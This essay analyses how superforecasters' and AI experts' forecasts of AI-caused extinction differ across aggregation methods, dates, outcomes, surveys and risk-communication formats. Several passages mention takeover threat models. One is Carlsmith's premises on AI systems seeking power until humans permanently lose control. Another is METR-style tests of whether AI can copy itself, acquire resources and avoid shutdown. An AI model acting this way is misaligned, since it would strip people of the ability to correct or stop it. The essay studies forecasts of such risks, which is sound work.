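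Satopää and colleagues did better still by *extremizing*, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one to push the forecast away from 50%. The idea is that each forecaster has only part of the available information and is therefore too cautious. A power of 1.5 would turn the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% into 0.02% and 0.5%, and raise the odds ratio between the groups from 8 to 23. But on the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the pooled forecasts worse by the logarithmic score, so extremizing isn't safe to apply by default.

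The case for the arithmetic mean is based on expected value. *metaculus and medians* gives the example of a forecast of monkeypox infections. The headline median was about 250,000 cases, but the forecast also gave a 10% chance of nearly 5 million or more, and its mean was 1.7 million, about seven times the median. The mean is the relevant figure for deciding how much to prepare, because a small chance of a huge outbreak adds a lot to the expected harm.

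That argument doesn't transfer directly to the tournament. The monkeypox forecast covers many possible case counts, and its mean is by definition the expected number of cases. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so a single probability is all you need to calculate the expected deaths. The question is how to get that probability from 88 people who disagree. The arithmetic mean is the right answer if you think of the forecasters as rival theories, exactly one of which is correct, and give each the same chance of being the correct one. The overall probability is then

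P(extinction) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Supporters of the geometric mean accept this for models built on assumptions that can't all be true, but doubt that it applies to people who share most of their evidence and weigh it differently.

If nine forecasters answer 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to one in a billion, their arithmetic mean is 1.23%. It would still be 1.11% if everyone except the most worried forecaster had answered zero. Critics think it is overconfident to let one person's answer nearly override the other eight. Defenders reply that a one-in-nine chance that the most worried person is right accounts for most of the expected deaths, and that the sensible response is to find out whether that person's answer can be ruled out. Both points are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on why the nine disagree. The arithmetic mean is too high if most of the low answers reflect knowledge,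 but it may be closer to the truth if they reflect a habit of writing down tiny numbers for strange events.

The median is a sensible choice for the tournament's purpose of reporting what two groups believe, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a zero means. It also has some support as a forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 resolved questions, it found that the participants' median answers were more accurate than individuals' answers by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians also beat the crude rule of assuming no change, which individuals had failed to do, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

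### Rounding

People asked for a small probability tend to pick a number such as 0%, 1% or 5%. The background reading that FRI gave participants may have encouraged this, because four of the seven earlier estimates it listed of the risk from AI were 5%.

When answers cluster like this, the median can stay on one popular answer while several people join or leave the group, then change abruptly to the next. The apparent precision of the superforecasters' 0.38% means little, because it is midway between two people's answers and may be a figure that nobody gave. For instance, answers of 0.25% and 0.5% average 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%.

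If superforecasters had to answer in whole percentages, one who believed the risk was 0.38% would have to choose between 1%, which is 1.6 bits from the experts' median, and 0%, which is infinitely many bits away.

A forecaster's record can show whether their 70% forecasts come true more often than their 60% forecasts, but it's much harder to show that someone can tell 0.38% from 1%. Out of 1,000 unrelated events, about four should happen if each has a 0.38% chance, and about ten if each has a 1% chance. Telling the two apart with any confidence takes hundreds of similar questions, and the tournament had 172 questions of every kind. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic events a year or two away, where probabilities this small rarely came up. Their record is a good reason to believe that they thought AI extinction by 2100 was very unlikely, but it provides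 much less support for 0.38% over 0.2% or 1%.

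## Does the gap change with the date and the kind of disaster?

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2100, it was only 7.9 times as high, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 2.62 compared with 0.02 for 2030.

### Extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Hadshar gives the medians for all three dates:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds (bits) |
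|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 7.6 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 3.0 |

The forecasts are cumulative, so the figure for 2100 includes the risk before 2050, and the figure for 2050 includes the risk before 2030. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a rough estimate of how much risk each group saw in each period. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

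| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1.08% | 1.05 | 36 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.35% | 1.9% | 1.55 | 5.4 |

The experts gave the higher figure in every period, so the total gap in percentage points grows with each period added. But the ratio for the whole time to 2100 is an average of the three ratios in the table, weighted by the superforecasters' risk in each period. About 92% of that risk falls after 2050, when the ratio is 5.4, so the very large ratio for the years before 2030 hardly affects the average.

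The experts place 37% of the century's risk before 2050, compared with 8% for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at about 0.054%, and then falls to 0.038%. The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk rises almost fivefold, from 0.0015% to 0.007%.

Karger and colleagues say that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. That is true in percentage points, but in log-odds the specialists' extra pessimism about extinction was greatest for 2030.

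Another way to measure the gap is to count how many years later the superforecasters' estimate reaches the same level as the experts'. The experts put the risk at 0.02% by 2030. The superforecasters' estimate reaches that level in the 2040s, 13 to 19 years later, depending on how one interpolates between the forecast dates. The superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% by 2100, a level the experts' estimate reaches between 2037 and 2045, at least 55 years earlier.

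The two groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' answer was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. That 14-year difference could explain much of the gap in the 2030 forecasts, but not the gap for 2100. Shifting all the experts' risk forecasts 14 years later would lower their 3% for 2100 only to about 2.5%.

The 200-fold ratio for 2030 is also the least reliable number in the first table, because it depends on a tiny forecast. If the superforecasters' median had been one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the ratio would have been 20, while the gap in percentage points would still have rounded to 0.02. The experts' individual answers for 2030 also differed by a factor of about ten billion.

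Participants also had little reason to be careful about the exact figure, since reciprocal scoring didn't cover 2030. If a forecast for that year is scored on the outcome, using the logarithmic score, someone who says 0.02% instead of 0.0001% scores only 0.0002 nats worse if humanity survives, and nobody can receive a prize if humanity goes extinct.

### Beyond 2100

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

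Here the gap shrinks on both scales, from 5 points to 4 and from 2.7 bits to 1.3. The gap in points shrank because the superforecasters added 2 points of risk for the twenty-second century, while the experts added 1. These numbers are very round, so a single popular answer could have produced the difference. The survey question also didn't say that AI had to be the cause of human extinction, so the answers may include other dangers.

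A second version of the question assumed only that, in some year by 2070, world economic output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 3% and 5%. The gap stayed at 2 percentage points but halved in bits, from 1.6 to 0.8.

When both groups assumed AGI, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap widened from 1.8 to 5 percentage points but narrowed in log-odds, from 3.2 to 2.7 bits.

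A later FRI project brought together 22 people with strong views, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40% and 30%, so the gap narrowed from 8.4 bits to 0.6. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

That seems right for those 22 people, but the 1,000-year question covered more than extinction. It also included cases where AI caused the population to fall by half or more and human wellbeing to drop sharply. Some of the sceptics may have changed their estimates because of these extra outcomes rather than the longer period.

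### Catastrophe and other dangers

For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians come from the 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts:

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 | 5.1 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
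| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

As with extinction, the gap on catastrophe grows in percentage points for later dates and shrinks in bits. At every date, the gap is larger for catastrophe than for extinction in points, but smaller in bits. For 2100, the catastrophe gap is almost four times the extinction gap in points, but its odds ratio is 6.3, compared with 8.1 for extinction.

The larger gap in percentage points for catastrophe matters if a government wants to keep a risk below a fixed limit. Karger uses 5% as an example. The experts' estimate for catastrophe is well above that limit and the superforecasters' is below it, so the two groups would disagree about whether the government needed to act. Both groups' estimates for extinction are already under 5%.

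In log-odds, the groups disagree about nuclear war almost as much as they do about AI. The nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.5%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%. That is a gap of 2.8 bits, compared with 3.0 bits for AI. In percentage points, though, the nuclear gap is only 0.43, about a sixth of the AI gap.

Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical probabilities, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. This result counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might give higher numbers for everything. Forecasters have much more historical evidence about asteroids than about AI.

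For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median forecast was 20% among experts from all fields and 9% among superforecasters. This gap is larger than any AI gap in the tables when measured in percentage points (11), but smaller than all of them when measured in bits (1.3).

Individual participants also disagreed more about the risk of extinction from AI than from nuclear war. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) finds that among the nonzero yearly risks that all participants predicted, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for AI and about 5,800 times the 5th for nuclear war.

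### Does a catastrophe happen, and does it kill everyone?

Extinction by 2100 would have to involve a catastrophe along the way. If the population fell by only 10% every five years from 2022, there would still be about 1.5 billion people in 2100, so getting down to 5,000 requires a much faster collapse at some point. This means you can write the chance of extinction as two probabilities multiplied together:

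P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives an estimate of the last term, the chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. For 2100, it is 0.38/2.13, or 18%, for superforecasters and 3/12, or 25%, for experts. The ratio between the groups then splits in the same way:

7.9 = 5.6 × 1.4

The experts thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely, and that a catastrophe was 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction. On a logarithmic scale, about 84% of the gap concerns whether a catastrophe happens, and 16% concerns whether it kills everyone. (These are logarithms of probabilities, because odds don't multiply in this way.)

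Some teams argued that AI would have little reason to track down the millions of people in very remote places. This argument is a reason to doubt that a catastrophe would kill everyone, but not that a catastrophe would happen. If the superforecasters dropped it and accepted the experts' 25% chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, while keeping their own 2.13% chance of a catastrophe, their extinction estimate would rise only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they instead accepted the experts' 12% chance of a catastrophe and kept their own 18% chance that it would kill everyone, their estimate would rise to 2.1%.

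If the superforecasters adopted only the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, the gap of 2.62 percentage points would shrink by 1.76 points. If they adopted only the experts' estimate of the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, it would shrink by 0.15 points. They would have to adopt both estimates to close the remaining 0.71 points.

The 84% share is specific to 2100:

| Date | Extinction given catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction given catastrophe, AI experts | Share of gap from catastrophe | Share from extinction given catastrophe |
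|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5.7% | 67% | 33% |
| 2050 | 4.1% | 22% | 53% | 47% |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 84% | 16% |

For 2050, the two parts of the gap are almost equal. They are also equal for 2100 among the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' answers. The median chance of catastrophe was 1.82% among these 16 superforecasters and 3% among these 5 experts. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 4.8% for the superforecasters and 8% for the experts. Five experts are too few to show that the split for the full group is wrong, but the split clearly depends on whom you ask and about which date.

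### The trouble with dividing medians

All these conditional figures come from dividing one median by another, and the result can be very different from what a typical forecaster believes. Take three imaginary people:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 0.9% | 10% |

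The median person in this group thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, but dividing the group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe gives 45%.

Something similar happens with an earlier survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison. It put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 at 5%, and the chance that AI would cause extinction also at 5%. Dividing one by the other would mean that any AI disaster that killed a billion people was certain to kill everyone else. Few respondents probably believed that. More likely, many gave the same round number to both questions.

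With the individual forecasts, one can do the division for each person and then take the median. This avoids the problem, except for anyone who answered zero to both questions, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Asking people directly would be better still, but the XPT had no conditional questions about AI extinction, and the follow-up survey's questions were conditional on AGI, not on a catastrophe.

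In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the forecasting website Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. By late 2025, 309 people had forecast on this question and the estimate was 30%. The chance of extinction should be lower, because a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive.

The Metaculus estimate has also fallen from 65% in September 2024 to 30%. That change is 2.1 bits, more than three times the distance between the 18% and 25% that come from dividing the tournament's medians. Metaculus forecasters are a single crowd, so their answers can't show how far apart superforecasters and experts are. But the size of the change suggests that people's views on this question are too unsettled for a difference between 18% and 25% to mean much.

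## Do other surveys and forecasts find a gap of this size?

Later studies have found gaps with odds ratios from about 3 to about 200, compared with 8.1 in the 2022 tournament. The largest gap comes from a project that chose participants because they disagreed. Most of the other figures cover permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. In the newest surveys, superforecasters and experts largely agree about how far AI will advance, which is a different question from whether it will cause human extinction.

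### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The 22 people whose forecasts for the next 1,000 years were so close took part in an eight-week FRI study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected each of them to put the risk above 10%.

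The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. This doesn't quite match the XPT's definition of extinction. A disaster that left 4,000 survivors, whose descendants later repopulated the planet, would count as extinction in the XPT but not as an existential catastrophe under this definition. If 500,000 people survived and their numbers never recovered, that would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction in the XPT.

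The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians were 19.9 percentage points apart, a ratio of 167, or 7.7 bits in log-odds (an odds ratio of 208). The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, below the worried group's lowest of 2.4%.

Choosing people by their views guarantees a gap. If every sceptic is below 1% and every worried participant is above 10%, the medians must be at least 3.5 bits apart, more than the 3.0 bits between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. A few participants fell outside these limits, with opening forecasts as high as 3% among the sceptics and as low as 4% in the worried group.

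The same cut-offs would split a single group almost as sharply. Among the XPT's AI experts, those who put the risk below 1% and those who put it above 10% would have medians of very roughly 0.3% and 30%, about 7 bits apart.

We can split the 7.7 bits into three parts using the tournament's medians, if we ignore the small difference in definitions. The typical superforecaster (0.38%) and the typical AI expert (3%) are 3.0 bits apart. The sceptics were more sceptical than the typical superforecaster, which adds 1.7 bits, and the worried group was more worried than the typical AI expert, which adds the other 3.0. More than half of the gap therefore comes from how FRI chose the participants.

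Participants' forecasts changed little over eight weeks of argument. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of those six said they did so because of the policy response to AI. At the time, GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention to AI.

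The participants also searched for questions whose answers could bring them closer together by 2030. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for every pairing of a sceptic with a worried participant. In the median pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the worried participant's was 22.9%, and learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

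Most of that reduction would come from METR finding nothing, which would lower the worried participant's forecast to 19.4%. A positive finding would raise that forecast to 30.5% and the sceptic's only to 0.22%, widening the gap in percentage points.

### Lesser harms and longer periods

The same 22 people also forecast less extreme outcomes. One question covered the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Other questions covered the wider range of bad outcomes counted in the thousand-year forecasts, including average wellbeing below 4 on a 10-point scale.

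| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Worried group | Difference in points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 | 7.7 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 | 5.5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

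The last two rows help explain why the groups' forecasts were closer over a 1,000-year horizon. Counting more kinds of harm while keeping the 2100 deadline narrows the gap by 5.0 bits, and extending the deadline then narrows it by another 2.1 bits. Most of the narrowing in log-odds therefore comes from including outcomes less extreme than extinction.

The opposite seems true when the gap is measured in percentage points. Counting more kinds of harm widens it from 19.9 points to 27.4, and only the longer period narrows it. Karger's view that much of the disagreement is about timing fits the figures in points better than those in bits.

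The two groups differed on timing. The worried group put the chance of a bad outcome at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% over the rest of the thousand years. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These are separate medians, so they needn't add up to the thousand-year totals.) Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

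The disagreement was widest over AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, which the worried group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%, a gap of 9.4 bits. For people using AI to cause extinction on purpose, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a gap of 4.1 bits. The sceptics gave the higher number on only one outcome, a large drop in human wellbeing by 2100 caused by misuse of AI, which they put at 4% and the worried group at 2%.

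### The review of Carlsmith's argument

Another comparison between superforecasters and people who study AI risk comes from a review of Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith was an analyst, then commissioned Good Judgment, under a $231,000 contract, to have superforecasters review the argument.

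The superforecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) sets their medians beside the original estimates:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
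| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until humans permanently lose control | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
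| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The overall estimates differ by 4 percentage points, a factor of 5, or 2.4 bits, which is a little less than the tournament's 3.0 bits. But a year after writing the report, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a later summary of the argument. At exactly 10%, the gap would be 9 points, or 3.5 bits.

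The superforecasters' stated 1% is also about five times the 0.2% they would get by multiplying their median estimates for each premise. This may be partly because the product of the medians isn't the median of everyone's products. People may also underestimate the probability of later premises when they have to imagine that several earlier ones are true. Critics of arguments with many steps have long warned about this, and Good Judgment asked the superforecasters about it directly. Using 0.2% instead of 1% would widen the gap with Carlsmith's original 5% to 4.7 bits.

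The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which cover timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The remaining three premises multiply to 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, a fiftyfold difference. So the superforecasters accepted that people would probably build powerful AI and struggle to make it safe, but doubted that it would then take over.

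Part of the fiftyfold difference comes from disagreement over whether permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith points out is largely a question of ethics. Without the premise that it does, the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is 5.4% using Carlsmith's figures and 0.5% using the superforecasters'. The gap falls from 4.7 bits to 3.4.

Carlsmith is also only one person, and people who write long reports about a danger may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Twelve other reviewers, including AI safety researchers and several philosophers, answered nearly the same survey. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of 2.75%. This median is 1.75 percentage points above the superforecasters' 1%, or 2.8 times as high, a difference of 1.5 bits in log-odds.

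This median is very uncertain because there were only twelve reviewers. If they were a random sample of such people, the 96% confidence interval would run from 0.4% to 30%, which includes the superforecasters' figure. The reviewers' estimates are therefore only weak evidence of a gap between the groups, and they can't show whether any gap is larger or smaller than the tournament's.

These figures don't estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. They stop at 2070 and exclude disasters that people deliberately use AI to cause, both of which lower the probability. They also include futures in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost control, which raises it. There is no reason to expect these differences to cancel out.

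In a separate question, the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 and gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The XPT's superforecasters, on a similar assumption, had given a 3% chance of extinction by the same date. The 6% figure may be higher because existential catastrophe includes more outcomes than extinction, but the forecasters and the definitions of AGI also differed.

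Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Carlsmith didn't find the written reviews very persuasive, and had doubts about how much weight to give superforecasters on such distant questions.

### AI researchers in general

FRI recruited some of the XPT's experts through organisations that work on existential risk, but a much larger survey suggests that this didn't inflate their median by much. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked about the danger in several ways:

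| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

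The question with the 100-year limit is closest to the tournament's, though its deadline is 2123 and its outcome includes disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, which is 2 percentage points (0.8 bits) above the XPT experts' 3%. The two figures would match if the typical researcher thought three fifths of the risk was extinction and the rest disempowerment. Nobody asked the researchers to divide the risk, so this is only a plausible reading.

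Grace and colleagues had no superforecasters to compare the researchers with. Comparing the researchers with the tournament's superforecasters, who gave 0.38%, would produce a gap of 4.6 points, a ratio of 13, or 3.8 bits. Some of that gap would come from differences between the two questions, so it shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

The wording had a large effect. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the answers. The difference between these two similar groups of researchers is 1.1 bits, more than a third of the tournament's gap.

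The researchers also disagreed widely among themselves. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, even though the median was as low as 5%.

Smaller groups with a particular interest in AI risk give far higher estimates. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% bracket, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. If we take 50% as the median, it was 4.2 bits above the researchers' 5%. The comparison is loose because the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had slightly reworded the question from Grace and colleagues. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is 2.7 bits above the researchers' 5%, a gap nearly as large as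 the one between the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

Which experts you ask can therefore matter about as much as whether you ask experts or superforecasters. An expert median of 3% is in line with a broad sample of AI researchers but much too low to represent people who work on AI safety.

Public figures' estimates are even harder to compare. People in the AI industry often give a *p(doom)*, their personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people with the same p(doom) could therefore differ on the risk of extinction by as much as the tournament's medians do.

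### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Superforecasters and experts in the XPT disagreed about short-run AI progress. On three benchmarks, the experts had given the eventual score a higher probability than the superforecasters had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the results. The superforecasters had given the eventual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, a 9.3% chance, and the experts 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

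On those tests, and on the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, the gap was between 1.4 and 2.1 bits. So the two groups disagreed about near-term progress in the same direction as about extinction, but less strongly. The gap was larger, at 3.3 bits, on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Since June 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, whereas XPT participants spent about 50 hours on the tournament.

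The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters had very similar views of AI's future when surveyed in April and May 2026. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. AGI was defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

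In the XPT, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts. The definitions differ, so the dates don't show exactly how much either group's views have changed, but the superforecasters no longer expect a longer wait than the experts. Their median date for AI succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was also earlier, at 2028 compared with 2030 for the experts.

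The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is the most important technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11% and superforecasters 8.5%, a difference of 2.5 points, or 0.4 bits. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them.

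Beliefs about extinction can change separately from beliefs about AI progress, so the gap on extinction may not have closed too. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' expected dates for human-level AI became 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording of the question. The median chances of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10% on the two questions that appeared in both surveys. In FRI's 2023 study, the sceptics and the worried group agreed almost perfectly about the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but were 7.7 bits apart on existential catastrophe.

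People who expect AI to have an enormous effect may also expect that effect to be good. In the spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

Neither the 2023 studies nor the spring 2026 survey repeated the tournament's exact question about extinction. The next LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, as the survey's main finding, that experts and superforecasters both think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity, so two groups could agree that it will probably happen and still give chances of extinction as different as 0.38% and 3%.

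## Why does the same gap look large in one format and small in another?

People judge the difference between two risks largely by the numbers they see, and the same two forecasts can be expressed in very different numbers. Survival chances of 99.6% and 97% look almost alike, but describing extinction as "eight times as likely" in the second forecast makes the disagreement sound serious. In experiments, format can change people's judgements a great deal, though most of this research is on medical risks.

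### Five ways to write the gap

| Format | Superforecasters | AI experts | How the gap reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 points apart |
| Ratio | 1 | 7.9 | About eight times as likely |
| 1 in X | 1 in 263 | 1 in 33 | Two very different denominators |
| Survival | 99.6% | 97% | Nearly the same |
| Expected deaths | 30 million | 240 million | 210 million apart |

The percentages show that both groups think extinction is unlikely, but a gap of 2.6 points looks negligible. The ratio makes the gap look large but leaves out the size of the risks. "Eight times as likely" would also describe risks of eight in a million and one in a million, so readers can't tell from it whether either risk is worth worrying about.

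A chance of 1 in 33 is easy to imagine as one pupil in a large class. Comparing it with 1 in 263 is harder because the bigger number belongs to the smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators for this sort of reason. With a shared denominator, the forecasts are 300 in 10,000 and 38 in 10,000.

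Survival figures emphasize that both groups think AI probably won't wipe out humanity this century, but make an eightfold difference in risk almost invisible.

Expected deaths reflect how many people extinction would kill, but no forecaster thinks 30 million people will die, because either nearly everyone dies or the event doesn't happen. The figures also leave out AI catastrophes short of extinction. If each of those killed exactly 800 million people, the fewest that the tournament counted as a catastrophe, the two groups' forecasts would raise expected deaths to roughly 44 million for superforecasters and 312 million for experts.

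### Percentages and "1 in X"

The experiment closest to the tournament gap was about immigration, not health. Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, asked 534 residents of Trento, Italy, to judge an increase in immigration. About half read that immigrants had gone from 2.5% of the population in 2001 to 6.6% in 2011. The others read that the share had gone from 1 in 40 to 1 in 15, which is almost exactly the same change. In the percentage group, 54.1% called the increase high or very high, compared with 76.5% in the "1 in X" group.

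That 22-point difference makes the gap look somewhat larger, because the researchers grouped the answers in the way that gave the largest effect. If we count only people who answered "very high", the shares are 19.1% and 32.9%, a difference of about 14 points.

Dickson and colleagues think people attend to whichever number changes. Going from "1 in 40" to "1 in 15" changes the denominator by 25, while going from 2.5% to 6.6% changes the percentage by only 4.1 points. The tournament's denominators are 230 apart and its percentages 2.62 points apart, so on this account "1 in X" should exaggerate the gap between the forecasters even more. But the effect isn't fully reliable. Dickson and colleagues mention an earlier Italian study that didn't find it and a review that concluded it was weaker than researchers had first believed.

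Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, tested more formats on about 1,770 people in Britain. Participants imagined receiving an estimate of their own risk of dying if they caught the virus. Each person saw five risks between 0.1% and 20%, all in the same format, and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. For risks of 1% and above, "1 in X" produced ratings about 30 points higher than percentages did. "X in 100" raised ratings by about 10 points and "X in 1,000" by about 13.

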